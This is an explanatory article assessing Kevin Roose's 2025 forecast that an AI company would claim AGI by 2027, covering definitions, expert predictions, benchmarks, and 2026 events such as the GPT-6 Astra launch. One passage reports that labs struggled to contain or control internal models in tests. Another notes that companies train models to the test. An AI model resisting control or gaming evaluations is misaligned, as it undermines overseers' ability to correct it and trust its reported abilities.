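# Kevin Roose's "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." and its forecast of artificial general intelligence

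## What the column predicted

*Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.* is a column by the American journalist Kevin Roose, published in *The New York Times* on 14 March 2025. Roose forecast that at least one company would announce, probably in 2026 or 2027, that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also argued that the institutions that would have to cope with AGI were not ready for it. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build AGI. Roose used the term for an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which includes drafting a contract or debugging a program but not physical tasks such as fixing a sink. Others define AGI differently, and much of the argument over the column stems from those differences.

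Roose was the paper's technology columnist at the time and co-hosted its podcast *Hard Fork* with the journalist Casey Newton. He has since left the paper after a decade there. His website now lists him as a contributing writer at *The Atlantic* and co-host of *Machine Gods*, a podcast about AI that he and Newton make with NPR. His book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), on the race to build AGI, draws on more than 150 interviews with executives and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His closeness to people in the industry helped him learn what the companies expected, but some critics held it against him.

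Other prominent journalists were making similar arguments. Newton had published "The phony comforts of AI skepticism" in December 2024, complaining that skeptics looked only at what AI could not yet do while the people building it kept expanding what it could do. On 4 March 2025 Roose's colleague Ezra Klein released an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Soon after Roose's column, Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* urged people outside the technology industry to join the discussion. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review* with the technology critic Max Read, treats the four pieces as a single call for attention, aimed mostly at progressive journalists and policymakers. Klein passed on his sources' estimate that AGI would arrive in two to three years, while Roose gave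 a date as his own prediction.

### An announcement, and three further claims

The column's dated prediction is the part that spread. The veteran Apple reporter Philip Elmer-DeWitt posted it on his blog, in *Kevin Roose has seen the future of Artificial Intelligence*. Roose predicts that "one or more A.I. companies will claim they've created an artificial general intelligence." A company could make that claim because its engineers believe it or because it is about to sell shares, and the prediction would come true whether or not the system deserved the name. A company that built AGI but kept quiet about it would leave the prediction unfulfilled.

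Roose wrote "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year", so the deadline is the end of 2027. Boys Who Cried AI's *Kevin Roose*, an entry on a website that keeps score of AI predictions, gives the "predicted arrival" as 2026. That leaves out 2027 and treats a forecast that companies would announce AGI as a forecast that it would arrive. The second mistake is understandable, because later in the column Roose says people should start preparing even if AGI "arrives a decade later than I expect — in 2036, rather than 2026". So he did expect AGI itself at about the same time as the announcement. The column contains an explicit forecast about what companies will say and an implied one about what they will have, and only the explicit one is easy to score.

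Roose's forecast comes true if a company publicly states by the end of December 2027 that one of its systems is AGI, and fails if none does. Roose wrote "probably" and gave no percentage, so it is hard to say how much a miss should count against him. It is less clear whether a claim counts when an executive speaks only for themselves or about another company's product. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a research association, discusses one example of each from September 2026.

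Roose made three further claims that are harder to test. One was that people would dispute whether the announced system counts as AGI. Only near-universal agreement could refute this, and that is unlikely because AGI has so many definitions. The claim also protects his forecast, since the existence of a dispute can no longer count against it.

He then made his substantive claim, that the quarrel would mostly not matter because very powerful AI systems would exist whatever people called them. Systems that do a large share of what skilled people do, both in tests and in ordinary workplaces, would support this claim. An announcement followed by little change would count against it, as would a dispute over the label that had large consequences of its own.

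Finally, he said that institutions were unprepared as of March 2025. Anyone can check which laws, plans and safeguards existed then, but whether they were sufficient depends on what one expects from AI. A reader who expects it to spread slowly, like earlier office software, may think they were adequate. Even Klein, who shared Roose's worry, told his listeners that "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare".

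### Four definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. It was meant as a contrast to "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules within one narrow field. For years it was used mainly by a small group of researchers whom colleagues regarded as cranks. OpenAI and others adopted it in the 2010s, and its meaning has kept changing since.

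Roose's definition is about the breadth of tasks a system can do. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, argued in the *Taipei Times* (2025) that Roose and Klein meant AI that can do almost any *individual* cognitive task as well as a person. Lichfield thought such a system might still be useless in an office, where people weigh conflicting priorities, abandon failing plans and respond to social cues, and few problems are clearly defined.

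OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). This definition requires the system to work by itself and to outperform people, while Roose's requires only that it match them. But "most" is less demanding than Roose's "almost all". OpenAI's definition also isn't restricted to cognitive work, so a strict reader could count nursing and construction, which Roose's leaves out.

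Another definition of AGI was based on profit. In *the ai backlash backlash*, a newsletter from the week of Klein's interview, Max Read quotes a report by the news site *The Information* on the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems had the "capability" to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The decision was left to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. On 28 October 2025 the two companies changed the agreement so that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. They revised the partnership again in July 2026, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI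 Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2025, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*). The fields he had in mind were biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.

A single system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. By OpenAI's own figures, as listed by the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark for automating work. A successor that did as well in all of Amodei's other fields, but no better at automating work, would have a strong case under Amodei's definition. It would probably fail OpenAI's, because it would leave more than half of the practical tasks undone when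 working alone. This is uncertain because OpenAI's definition depends on whether people would do worse, and the AutomationBench result has no human score for comparison. Whether the system met the $100 billion threshold would depend on things unrelated to intelligence, such as prices and competitors.

These definitions measure different things. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued on these grounds in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term before the companies did, told Musser that a truly general system would learn from far less text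 and use far less computing power than today's models do. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI had already arrived when Roose made his forecast. By Bach's standard, a company could announce AGI in 2027 and still be far from achieving it.

### The objection that the term is empty

Read concluded, more harshly, that journalists should stop using the term AGI. "I don't think it means anything," he told CJR, because no widely accepted definition includes a way to measure whether AGI has been reached. In his newsletter he went further and argued that no such definition could exist, since people settle what "intelligence" means through culture and politics as much as through science. He also objected that talk of AGI treats a gradual process as one imagined moment, so people wait for that moment and neglect what AI is already doing. At the time, declaring AGI would have let OpenAI end its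 partnership with Microsoft, so Read thought journalists who treated AGI as real and near were doing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a large favour.

Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the publication Tech Policy Press, illustrated the problem by tracing the term through Klein's interview with Buchanan. They first described AGI as "doing basically anything a human being could do behind a computer — but better". They narrowed this to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", then broadened it to a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can, which one of them hedged with "something like that". They ended with "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs", which Salvaggio points out also describes calculators and automated telephone switchboards. The meaning shifted about five times in one conversation, even though Klein is a careful interviewer and Buchanan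 is a former White House adviser. The AI Now Institute adds that such vagueness protects the people making the predictions, because it is hard to contest a claim when its terms keep changing.

Read is right about the lack of agreement, and nothing has changed since. The AGI Society wrote in September 2026 that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* makes the related point that every available test of AI ability has flaws, much as IQ tests do for people. Read's stronger claim, that AGI cannot be measured even in principle, is less convincing. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Those may be the wrong tasks, but success at them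 can be measured. The field has plenty of measurable definitions but no way to make a company use one, so a company that announces AGI can choose whichever suits it, or none.

### Roose's answer

Roose expected a dispute over the definition of AGI and wrote that it would mostly not matter, because capabilities count for more than labels. This holds for much of his case. A hospital manager or a school superintendent needs to know whether software can read the scans or mark the essays, whatever it is called. Lichfield, a critic of the term, agreed in the Taipei Times that it does not matter whether any of these systems is "really" AGI. He took that as a reason to drop the word and keep asking what a given system does.

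The answer works less well where money is involved and when applied to the forecast itself. While a contract worth billions depended on a declaration of AGI, the label mattered a great deal to the parties, and Kagi News connects OpenAI's later use of the word with preparations for a stock flotation that could value the company at $850 billion. Roose also tied his only dated prediction to the label that he said would hardly matter. If he is right about labels, a company's announcement tells us little, and one made on schedule would do little to support the rest of what he wrote. The forecast would then depend mainly on the claim that very powerful systems will exist, and "very powerful" is, if anything, vaguer than "AGI". Lichfield had noticed writers on the subject retreating from one phrase to the other.

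Roose offered three arguments for taking the forecast seriously. First, insiders, who have the closest view of the technology, expect AGI soon. Second, the models keep getting better, and people who tried AI once and gave up on it have not noticed how quickly. Third, preparing too much is a smaller mistake than preparing too little, so preparation should begin now even if AGI arrives ten years later than forecast.

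## What AI insiders and other experts said, then and since

Roose's first argument concerned insiders, the executives and staff at the leading AI companies, who work with new systems months before the public does and tend to worry about what is coming. He found their worry significant because he had covered the rise of social media and didn't remember its founders warning anyone about their own products. He conceded that AI executives profit from talk of AGI, but replied that experts with no stake in the companies, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ben Buchanan, were saying similar things.

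"Similar" covers a lot here. The three executives and three outside experts he cited gave different dates for different achievements.

### The original statements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in early January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Two weeks later, amid rumours that it had already done so in secret, he posted, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). Roose relied on Altman's February essay, *Three Observations*, in which Altman wrote, without giving a date, that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said that OpenAI generally meant a system able to tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, "in many fields", which is well short of Roose's "almost all" cognitive tasks. In a footnote to the word AGI, he said he did not mean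 to affect the definitions in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in autumn 2024 that AGI was perhaps ten years away. By January 2025 he was saying "probably three to five years away", the estimate Roose used. On 17 March, three days after the column appeared, CNBC reported that he expected AI that could match humans at any task in five to ten years. It's hard to tell whether he had changed his mind or was applying a stricter definition. Even his shorter estimate puts AGI in 2028 at the earliest, just after the period Roose forecast.

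Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". He told Roose in a February 2025 interview that large numbers of AI systems much smarter than people at nearly everything might be a year or two away. He was the only one of the three executives whose dates matched Roose's, though he was describing something more capable than Roose's AGI.

The independent experts were less specific. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, predicted in May 2023 that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. He said he had little confidence in the estimate. Bengio, a professor in Montreal and one of the most cited AI researchers, gave the same range for superhuman AI that summer. Buchanan, in his March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, expected extraordinarily capable systems within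 a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency, which runs to January 2029. The definition of artificial general intelligence he called "canonical" was nearly the same as Roose's.

Roose was right that people without shares in AI companies were alarmed too. Hinton and Bengio thought that AI could surpass people within their own lifetimes or soon after, and that this was dangerous. But their estimates give little support for AGI arriving in 2026 or 2027 in particular. Roose relied mostly on Amodei and other people inside the companies for those dates.

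### Reasons to discount what insiders say

The most common objection is that insiders profit from the prediction. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI is central to AI companies' pitch to investors, and that always presenting AGI as about to arrive sustains investment in the chips and data centers the largest firms need. Max Read similarly told CJR that journalists help the companies raise money when they imply that an economic transformation is close. He wanted reporters to keep some distance from how the industry describes itself.

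A financial motive is a reason to give a statement less weight, though it doesn't make the statement false. It also doesn't explain all of the behavior equally well. Altman played down the rumors in January 2025 when he could have let them spread, and a company that only wanted to sell its product would not obviously warn that it might be catastrophic. The AI Now Institute responds that such warnings also make AI systems sound all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race with China, which helps the American companies. That seems a plausible explanation of executives' speeches.

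On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back releases, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Employees who want to stop training are arguing against their employer's main source of income, and probably against the value of their own shares, so their statements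 are fairly strong evidence that the worry Roose described is sincere. They are weaker evidence about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, since a model can be hard to control without being able to do almost everything a person can.

Sincere people can still be an unrepresentative group. Salvaggio points out that few skeptics go into AI development, because few students train for a career they consider impossible. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, is an example. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence when he was learning to program, and later running a reading group on the long-term future of AI at the payments company Stripe. When he left Stripe to work on AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, he did so because he already believed in AGI,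 not because he had seen unreleased models.

Selection explains why insiders are more optimistic than other people, but it doesn't explain why Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all became more confident between autumn 2024 and January 2025. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that publishes widely on AI, links the wider change of mood to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. So insiders were responding to new evidence, but because they were all responding to the same evidence, their agreement should count for less than three independent opinions would.

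Insiders have also been wrong before. Read wrote, a week before Roose's column, that they had been "whispering stuff like this for years" and had little credibility left on timelines. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars in pursuit of general advances in AI without reaching the program's own goals. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport cites Altman's January 2025 statement that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said they would do things like fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. OpenAI was still promoting similar errands in September 2026, when its launch video for the model GPT-6 Astra showed the system searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to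 Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that launch marks when agents could do such jobs dependably, Weil was early by a year or more.

At least one dated prediction has come roughly true. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded. OpenAI both chose the goal and judged the result, and "intern" is loosely defined. By the company's own later figures, its agents completed without help just under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Still, this was a specific prediction about a hard task. Read's complaint fits insiders' predictions about the economy better than their predictions about their own laboratories.

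### The survey of 475 researchers

Critics of Roose's argument often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, published in the same month as his column. It had 475 respondents, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The AI Now Institute quotes a related result, that 84% thought the neural network designs behind today's large models were insufficient for AGI.

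Salvaggio put the 76% figure near the top of an article headed *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. But the researchers were asked whether scaling would produce AGI, not when it would arrive. Scaling means making the same kind of model larger and training it with more data and computing power. The survey result is compatible with almost any timeline, since a researcher could think that scaling will never produce AGI but expect a new technique to do so in 2027, or think that scaling will work but take until 2060.

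The AAAI question does little to separate the two sides. Altman said in February 2026 that reaching AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", in a Forbes profile quoted by Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Someone who believes that could reasonably have answered "unlikely". The wording also leaves open what counted as a current approach in early 2025. Reasoning models were a few months old, and some respondents may have seen them as more scaling and others as something new.

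It also isn't clear how many people the percentage represents. Salvaggio and the AI Now Institute both give the size of the whole survey, but neither reports how many respondents answered this question or where they worked. The AAAI's members come from all of AI research, including logic, planning and robotics. Many have no stake in the companies' success, which is an advantage over Roose's insiders, but many also don't work on large language models and had not seen the unreleased ones. The survey does show that experts did not broadly agree in March 2025 that the existing path leads to AGI, though Roose's column could give the impression that they did.

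### How expectations have moved

Roose wrote his column when expectations that AGI would arrive soon were near a peak. According to 80,000 Hours, these expectations spread widely through the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, then sentiment shifted sharply toward longer timelines in the second half of 2025. Early in 2026 it shifted back, and many experts began predicting an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and so improve themselves faster and faster.

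Forecasters who published specific predictions have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Three weeks after Roose's column, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. In February 2026 they estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected, and moved their dates later. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, made a set of predictions in mid-January 2026. By early March she thought that her estimate of how long a software task AI could handle was clearly too low.

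Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. He had given Roose almost the same interval eleven months earlier, so his earliest date was now nearly a year later. At Davos that month, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50 percent, close to his earlier estimate. OpenAI's next research goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is three months after Roose's deadline, and AI research is only one of the jobs a system would have to do to meet his definition of AGI.

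The subtitle of Roose's 2026 book refers to the race to create an artificial *superintelligence*. His website describes a piece, apparently this column, as "Why I think we should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously." That is a milder claim than a dated forecast, and the site includes no assessment of the forecast's accuracy so far.

### Whether a company has claimed AGI

Altman has come close to claiming AGI several times and has usually taken it back. On a podcast in December 2025, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to Windows Central. He suggested that people stop arguing about AGI and define superintelligence instead. Two months later he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but within days he said he had meant this "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." Tech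 Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) reported that he said in New Delhi that same month that AGI felt "pretty close at this point".

The strongest candidate for a claim that AGI had arrived came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman closed that day's press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," but accounts of what else he said differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he said Astra qualifies as AGI. The remarks other outlets quote directly are more careful. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model," and according to Axios he left users to decide. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission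 concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company was not officially calling Astra AGI, and quotes Brockman's personal opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Brockman explains his view most fully in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch. He says that "in some ways" the AGI era has begun, and that Astra, its predecessor or its successor will cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also says OpenAI's founders once imagined a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

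OpenAI's launch text, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, opens with the slogan "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." The slogan doesn't use the term AGI, but it is almost exactly how Klein and Buchanan described AGI at the start of their 2025 conversation.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved. But Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which Fortune (2026) calls "a very unusual metric". On 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more of the processors that Nvidia sells to AI companies. OpenAI's chief scientist called that same day for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are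 coming* (2026). Huang has an obvious financial motive. His claim also doesn't match Roose's prediction that companies would claim "they've created" AGI, because Huang was talking about a customer's product.

In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo company founded by a former Google researcher, announced what it called the world's first "AGI-capable" model. The announcement could be said to fulfill Roose's forecast only on a very literal reading, because he set no minimum size for the companies he had in mind, and only if "AGI-capable" means AGI. His argument was about the leading laboratories and what their staff could see, and the forecast would mean little if any start-up's press release could fulfill it.

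As of early December 2026, the first part of the forecast is disputed. No leading AI company has formally announced that it has built AGI, so on a strict reading the forecast is unmet and has almost thirteen months left. A reader who accepts an executive's word can say that it came true on 3 September, when Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at a company launch that he thought AGI was here. The strict reading is better, because Brockman was asked directly whether OpenAI was declaring AGI and declined to say yes. But he came very close, much closer than most of Roose's critics would have predicted in March 2025.

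Roose expected people to argue over any claim that AGI had arrived, and they have. Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The market research firm Forrester, which quotes Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, agrees that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it accepts that AGI has arrived, and complains that independent experts keep changing the criteria.

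## Whether the models kept improving

Roose's second argument was that the models kept getting better, which outsiders can check more easily than what insiders believe. He pointed to larger models, new reasoning models, and programmers who had begun to supervise AI-written code.

This evidence was weakest on the gains from making models larger. In 2020 OpenAI researchers described "scaling laws" for how much better a model predicts text as it is scaled up, and companies spent heavily because of them. By late 2024 the gains from scaling seemed to be shrinking. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* relays reports from inside OpenAI that Orion, the planned successor to GPT-4, did not reliably outperform it.

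Users' reports were more encouraging, though hard to evaluate. Even Read, who wanted journalists to stop talking about AGI, accepted in early March 2025 that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022 and that people with no stake in the technology had found real uses for it. He used it himself to clean up audio transcripts. But he thought progress was slowing, and he acknowledged that he and others might be fooling themselves about how much time they saved.

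That left the reasoning models, which were the best reason to think Roose was right.

### How a reasoning model learns

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it good at imitating that text, but in a long calculation an early error can make every later step wrong. Reasoning models are then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which they learn from the results of their own attempts. OpenAI has not published its full training method, but the general approach is publicly known.

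Engineers give the model a problem whose answer they already know, such as a question from a math competition. The model writes out many attempts, each a chain of intermediate steps ending in an answer. A program compares each answer with the correct one or, if the task is to write code, runs the code and records whether it passes a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make steps like those in the successful attempts more likely and steps like those in the failures less likely. Over many problems, this strengthens habits that tend to produce right answers, without anyone having to specify them. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its first reasoning model, o1, learned this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one wasn't working.

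The model writes out the same kind of chain when people use it, and OpenAI found that o1 became more accurate both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. So companies had two new ways to use computing power to get better answers, just as making models larger seemed to be helping less. But OpenAI's charts plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, which means that with either method, each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the computing power used before.

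The improvement was obvious to people who tested models for a living. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* describes the models released between GPT-4 and o1 as incremental improvements. But the early version of o1 solved every text puzzle the newsletter had used on earlier models, including one about whether a car filled with helium would float away.

### From two questions to eleven

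The best-known figures come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high school students. OpenAI reported that, averaged over repeated attempts at the 2024 papers, its ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems (1.8 out of 15) and o1 solved 74% (11.1 out of 15).

Other published scores for GPT-4o include two in the appendix to the same announcement, 9.3% for a single attempt at each problem and 13.4% when the model tries each problem 64 times and its most common answer counts. OpenAI doesn't explain the 12% in its main text. Since o1's 74% is also a single-attempt score, the fairest comparison is with 9.3%, or 1.4 questions. With 64 attempts at each problem, GPT-4o scored 13.4% and o1 scored 83.3%. The choice of GPT-4o score makes little difference, because its lowest and highest are only about six-tenths of a question apart.

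The kind of test matters more, because an exam with short, checkable answers is close to ideal for a model trained on problems with such answers. ARC Prize, which runs a contest built on abstract puzzles, found that o1 did only modestly on them and asked what could explain the gap between that result and its exam scores. OpenAI's raters did not prefer the early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks. The company also warned that although o1 had beaten people with PhDs on a set of science questions, it was not more capable than a PhD in every respect.

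### What skeptics said in 2025

Three weeks before Roose's column, Gary Marcus made much the same point about checkable answers in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He argued that simply adding data and chips had failed to produce AGI. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used 15 times the computing power of its predecessor, but when Marcus tried it, it described an earthquake in Montana that never happened. He accepted that extra reasoning time would help with some problems. But he noted that every company was demonstrating it on math and coding, probably because developers can generate huge amounts of verified training data in those fields, and he doubted that it would work well in "the complexities of the open-ended real world".

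The other two skeptical arguments concerned what happens when people use AI. In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them a fifth.

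This was awkward for Roose, because part of his evidence was what programmers had told him. The trial shows that people can misjudge both how much AI affects their work and whether it helps or hinders them. It doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, because the participants were using the tools of early 2025 on large, mature projects that they understood far better than any model did.

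In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that AI would spread slowly. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, since organizations take time to change, and those where mistakes are dangerous have good reason to take longer. Their thesis is compatible with very rapid improvement in the models, so no benchmark result could refute it. It conflicts with Roose's inference from what the systems can do to how soon institutions will feel the effects.

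### Mathematics and benchmarks since then

The models have improved most in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, chosen from about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues call normal for work at this level. They very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

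Only about a fifth of these results were counterexamples, where a single case can disprove a conjecture, so most weren't lucky finds. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Tim Santens writes that he had thought another result "complete science fiction".

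Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes it as arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 through 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 26 months after the announcement of o1's score on a high school exam.

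In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he says anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics eventually contributes to the rest of science. The model also failed on nine in ten of the problems OpenAI posed, though a human mathematician given the same list would have solved far fewer than the model did.

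Other scores have risen too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's September model an overall score of 166, with 170 for math and 164 for software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software, so models were no longer good only at math. Epoch later listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, and in November it gave Fable 5.2 a record 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate it would have risen by between two and three points in those two months, but it rose by five.

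The gap that had puzzled ARC Prize has also closed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of ARC Prize's test, according to Latent Space. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Tasks such as filling in forms and updating customer records are not math, but a program can still check the results.

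### Results on real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why such scores can mislead. Designers often build benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train their models for the test. So Epoch took jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models' work by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In October the best two models earned 65% of the available marks on average.

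Hong (2026) reports a second round in November with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss which findings were important. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a hired contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

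Although no model met the pass mark on any of these jobs, the best model's average score rose from 65% to 82% in three weeks. The average is the better guide to the trend, but an employer who has to find and redo the remaining fifth of the work may save little. The sample is also small and comes from one unusual workplace.

OpenAI's figures for its own research are similarly mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. Staff presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage, so the rate for all their work may be lower. Still, doubling in seven months is fast, and these tasks were real work in a demanding job.

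In the wider software industry, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users who want it. These findings support both the programmers in Roose's column, who said AI was taking over the writing of code, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that this alone wouldn't transform an industry quickly. Still, a 30% rise in releases is substantial, and 20 months is too short a time to settle Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, which is about change over decades.

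### Whether the hardened skeptics were wrong

Roose said that the models were improving and that hardened skeptics, who treat AI progress as an illusion, were wrong about the technology and were giving people false comfort. It isn't clear whom he meant. Read observed that columns of this kind seldom named a target, and that when Casey Newton did name Marcus, he admitted that Marcus doesn't quite say that AI is fake.

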